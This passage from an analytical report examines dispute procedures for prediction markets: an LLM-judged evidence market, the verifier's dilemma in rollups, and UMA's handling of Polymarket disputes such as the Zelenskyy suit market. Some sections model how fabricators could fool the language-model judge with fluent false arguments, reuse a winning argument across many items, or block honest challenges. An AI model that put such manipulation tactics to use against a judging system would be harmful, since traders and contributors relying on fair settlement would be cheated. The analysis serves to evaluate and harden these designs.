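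### How a challenge would work

For markets resolved by evidence, Hossain and colleagues propose the following dispute procedure:

1. The judge issues a tentative verdict with its reasons.
2. A limited period opens in which any participant may challenge the verdict.
3. Would-be challengers bid for the right to do so by offering stakes. The proposal specifies a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but the runner-up's bid sets the price.
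4. The winner submits a written counter-argument.
5. The judge rules again, with the submission, its first verdict and reasons, and the counter-argument in front of it.
6. If the judge reverses its verdict, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward from the operator's transaction fees. Otherwise the operator keeps the stake.

The operator pays when the judge changes its verdict and collects the forfeited stake when it doesn't, so an operator who controls the judge has a financial reason to make it change its verdict less often. Giving forfeited stakes to someone else would remove that reason, but Hossain and colleagues count them as revenue towards the cost of running the judge.

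A challenger gains on average if

chance of success > (stake + cost of challenging) / (stake + reward + gain on shares).

The gain on shares is how much a successful challenge raises the value of the challenger's holdings. With a stake of $50, a reward of $5 and a cost of $1, someone without shares should challenge only if the chance of success is above 93%. For someone whose shares would rise by $20 in total value, the threshold is 68%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the stake. The calculations here and in the next two subsections are this report's own.

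| Stake | No shares | Shares would gain $20 | Shares would gain $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| $20 | 84% | 47% | 17% |
| $50 | 93% | 68% | 33% |
| $200 | 98% | 89% | 66% |

A contributor whose genuine item the judge has rejected can also recover money by winning a dispute. If she would receive the $3.47 payment as well as the $5 reward, she needs an 87% chance of winning to justify the $50 stake. If she would also get back a $13.81 submission deposit, she needs a 71% chance.

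### Who would challenge

Hossain and colleagues argue that a trader who knows the judge made a mistake can expect to profit from a dispute, while a trader without such information expects no gain and won't bother. But a challenger who is right still has to persuade the judge. If the laboratory technician who knows that an experiment never took place has no documents and thinks she has a 60% chance of convincing the judge, she would expect to lose $18 by challenging at the $50 stake.

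A trader who knows nothing about the item can, by contrast, profit from a false argument. Suppose a fluent but false argument reverses 40% of the judge's correct verdicts. A trader without shares would still lose $29 on average by making one. A trader whose shares would gain $100 from a reversal would make $11 on average.

In the contest that closes after 100 clauses, a trader would need about 1,500 shares for a single item to be worth $20. Most frivolous challenges would therefore lose money in a large market. In a market that closed after ten items, each item would matter more than ten times as much. Hossain and colleagues' claim is reasonable if traders have small holdings and the judge rarely reverses a correct verdict, but they have no measurements of how often a language model would reverse one.

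The auction can also be exploited, because it gives only one person the right to challenge. A fabricator whose fake has passed could outbid the honest challengers, submit a deliberately weak counter-argument, and give up the stake to protect the fake.

This can be expensive. An honest challenger with no shares, a 90% chance of success, a $5 reward and $1 of costs would bid up to $35. Blocking that person would cost the fabricator $35, ten times the payment for the item. Protecting all 30 fakes in the earlier attack this way would cost $1,050, far more than the $133.83 the fabricator expected to make from betting. Paying that much might still be worthwhile for a company that badly wants its model to win.

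Hossain and colleagues say that the operator must set upper and lower limits on stakes, to discourage frivolous disputes and prevent wealthy adversaries from dominating them, but they give no figures. An upper limit also makes it cheaper to block a challenge. If nobody may stake more than $20, the honest challenger can't bid the full $35, and the fabricator can match any bid. If the operator then chose at random among equal bids, a fabricator with nine accounts would have a 90% chance of beating one honest rival. It would be safer to let everyone who has staked money submit an argument and have the judge read them all, though that would add to the cost of judging.

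### When the same judge rules twice

Before the second ruling, a challenger can give the judge information that wasn't in the submission, such as evidence that the laboratory named in a report has no animal facility, or that a clause contains an exception the judge overlooked. Without new information, the same model judges the same fake again and may repeat its mistake.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure isn't "bulletproof", because the judge remains a central point of failure. Gensyn concedes that participants in an adversarial market with real money at stake will probe the judge harder than any benchmark does. It is working on better dispute mechanisms, which it says could make up for some of the judge's errors.

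Central control of disputes isn't unusual. Kalshi settles its own disputes, and Polymarket's staff did the same until early 2022. A company that decides disputes can at least be held responsible for a bad decision. But if a language model is the judge, anyone who finds an argument that works once can reuse it on many items before the operator notices.

### Why nobody may be checking

A dispute procedure is useful only if someone looks for mistakes. People whose evidence is wrongly rejected have a reason to dispute the decision, but no one has a similar reason to challenge an accepted fake, and finding one takes time.

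Software engineers call this the verifier's dilemma. It affects optimistic rollups, systems that process blockchain transactions elsewhere and post the results. The results stand unless somebody proves an error within a set period. *Looking for Attention* (2025) describes how people who could check the results may not bother, because they trust whoever posted them or expect someone else to do the work. Hossain and colleagues borrowed part of their dispute procedure from optimistic rollups.

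Suppose it costs $1 to check an accepted item, and a checker who finds a fake always wins the $5 reward. Checking then pays only if more than 20% of accepted items are fake. Suppose also that a fabricator's fakes always get past the judge, and that the fabricator loses a $5 deposit if one is exposed. The fabricator will keep sending fakes unless checkers examine at least 41% of items. But if the share of fakes falls below 20%, checkers stop looking and fabrication becomes profitable again. In this simple model, the market settles with about 20% of accepted items fake. The calculations here and in the next two paragraphs are this report's own.

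Raising the deposit doesn't reduce that share. With a $20 deposit, checkers need to examine only 15% of items to deter fabricators, but they still won't examine any unless a fifth are fake. To bring the share of fakes down to 5%, the operator would have to raise the reward for finding a fake to $20 or make checking cheaper. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) similarly warns that rewards for catching errors, or penalties for making them, don't necessarily make constant checking worthwhile.

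The operator could reward checkers for finding planted errors. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* describes how Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation, required participants to post wrong results occasionally so that verifiers had something to find. If one accepted item in five were a plant, a checker would break even even if there were no other fakes. The operator would pay about $41 in rewards to have 41 of 100 items checked, more than half of the $69.31 that the sponsor could lose on the market itself. Using fewer plants with larger rewards would cost the same, because the rewards have to cover the cost of every check.

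Planting false evidence in a public record also creates problems for the operator, which would have to compensate any traders who acted on it and remove the plants before settling the market. Publishing a sealed commitment to each plant beforehand would let the operator prove later that the item was its own. An employee who knew which items were plants could still sell the list, and none of this helps if checkers can't recognise a fake.

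Other remedies test the checkers. Arbitrum, a rollup, introduced challenges that penalise inattentive verifiers, and *Looking for Attention* proposes issuing such challenges at random. The paper concludes that infrequent tests and modest penalties can keep verifiers working. An evidence market would first have to appoint checkers who have money to lose, since a passing trader can't be penalised for failing to check.

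According to *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023), the dilemma had caused little trouble by late 2023 because existing rollups still relied on central operators to order transactions. An evidence market open to anonymous contributors would not necessarily have similar protection.

### How Polymarket settles disputes

The largest working example of staked disputes is UMA, the service that settles contested bets on Polymarket. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, which NexusFi puts at $750 for most markets. Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by posting the same amount. The first dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote by holders of UMA's digital tokens, who get more votes the more tokens they hold. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a sealed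 ballot that takes 48 to 96 hours, after which UMA fines the voters it counts as wrong.

The same paper reports that users dispute about 1.5% of proposals made through UMA, and Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. But the number of disputes has grown with the exchange. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, reports more than 1,150 disputed bets so far that year, already more than in all of 2025.

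*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54% of them, the final decision was "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed it. The paper treats these challenges as benign. They are evidence that people will put up money to correct a premature answer, but they offer little evidence of how well the system would detect a lie.

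A $750 bond does little to deter a trader with a large holding. Suppose a trader has 10,000 "yes" shares, which pay $10,000 in total if "yes" wins and nothing otherwise. Disputing a "no" is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 7% (our calculation, excluding any reward for winning the dispute).

### The suit market

On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a tailored black jacket. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* lists Reuters, the BBC and The New York Times among the many outlets that described his clothes as a suit or "suit-style".

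UMA had settled an identical question as "no" in May, after he wore a similar outfit. Bankless reports that this time someone proposed "yes", challengers disputed it and proposed "no", and others then challenged that. PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes.

| Date of dispute | "No suit yet" | "Yes" | "No suit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% | – |
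| 30 June | 93.76% | 6.00% | 0.24% |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 5.44% | 93.25% |

The market closed as "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. More than 57% of that, about $138 million, came in the last six days, when the market should already have been settled, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

In this market, "yes" was only ever a proposal and never won more than 8% of a vote, though people often describe the market as having flipped from "yes" to "no". Experienced traders weren't surprised, and PolymarketGuide notes that "yes" shares stayed below 20 cents throughout the final period.

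Whether the answer was wrong depends on what counts as a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition, but that most people would not think of it as a suit. Everybody had seen the same photographs, so the dispute was about what the question meant. A stake gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't settle what a term means when the rules don't define it.

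The fine for voting with the minority may have made the result more lopsided than voters' opinions were. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on blockchain prediction markets, explains that such a fine gives voters a reason to agree with the majority, whether or not it is right. This usually works because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on, but in the suit market the obvious answer was the precedent from May.

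### Voters who have also placed bets

Angry traders accused large token-holders of rigging the suit vote to protect their own bets. UMA's co-founder denied it, and The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, but the accusation was plausible because UMA doesn't stop people from voting on markets in which they hold shares.

In theory, manipulation should cost more than it can earn. UMA's tokens were worth $95 million in total at the time, so buying 65% of them would have cost about $62 million even if the price had not risen (own arithmetic). A manipulator could spend less, because winning a vote takes only 65% of the tokens that people actually vote with, and the manipulator may already own many of them. *SoK* found that the 13 largest accounts held more than 65% of the votes in October 2025.

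UMA has probably given at least one wrong answer this way. In March 2025, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States resolved to "yes". Craig notes in DL News that the two countries had no official agreement. One participant had cast 25% of the votes, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*. Polymarket said afterwards that this was "not a part of the future we want to build".

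The Journal's investigation found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. These conflicts of interest don't prove that those voters changed any results. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation and attributes the complaints to traders who lost.

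One voter, known as Scout, admitted to the Journal that he regularly bet on disputes he was voting on. He defended this by claiming that voters with nothing at stake spent "five minutes max" on their research. He has an interest in saying so, but his argument is another example of the verifier's dilemma, since the people willing to do the work often stand to gain from a particular answer.

Larger disputes followed in 2026. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes an argument over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" peace deal. The market had closed as "yes", with almost $480 million wagered, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт*. The losing side claimed that seven large holders had controlled more than half the votes, and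 that at least three accounts had both bet on "yes" and voted for it. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

### What Polymarket and UMA have changed

In August 2025, UMA began accepting proposed outcomes for Polymarket only from approved accounts, although anyone can still dispute a proposal. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) puts the number of accounts at 37. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* explains that inexperienced users had been proposing outcomes too early, which often cost them their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days. Disputes still rose in 2026, but trading also grew quickly, so the totals don't show whether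 the change helped.

Polymarket announced a larger change in October 2026. Its rebuilt system can settle markets through UMA, the data provider Chainlink or other sources, and the company planned to use it for new markets from 2 November, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). Automatic data could settle simple questions, such as the price of a currency, without a vote, but it wouldn't help decide what counts as a suit. Neither reform bars voters from judging markets they have bet on.

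Gensyn presents the evidence market's judge as an improvement on UMA because a language model would reread the evidence and arguments instead of counting tokens, as UMA does. A model doesn't own shares, so the conflicts of interest that the Journal documented would affect only the challengers. But UMA's voters could mostly look up what had happened and argue about the wording of the rules. The judge would also have to recognise invented documents about events that nobody else witnessed.

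A UMA dispute decides a whole market, which may be worth millions of dollars, so it can justify a $750 bond and several days of argument, whereas people in an evidence market would have to argue over individual items that each pay a few dollars. Removing the 30 fakes in the earlier example would take 30 successful challenges. If each earned a $5 reward, the total would be $150, which a 2% transaction fee would raise only if traders bought $7,500 worth of shares (own arithmetic).
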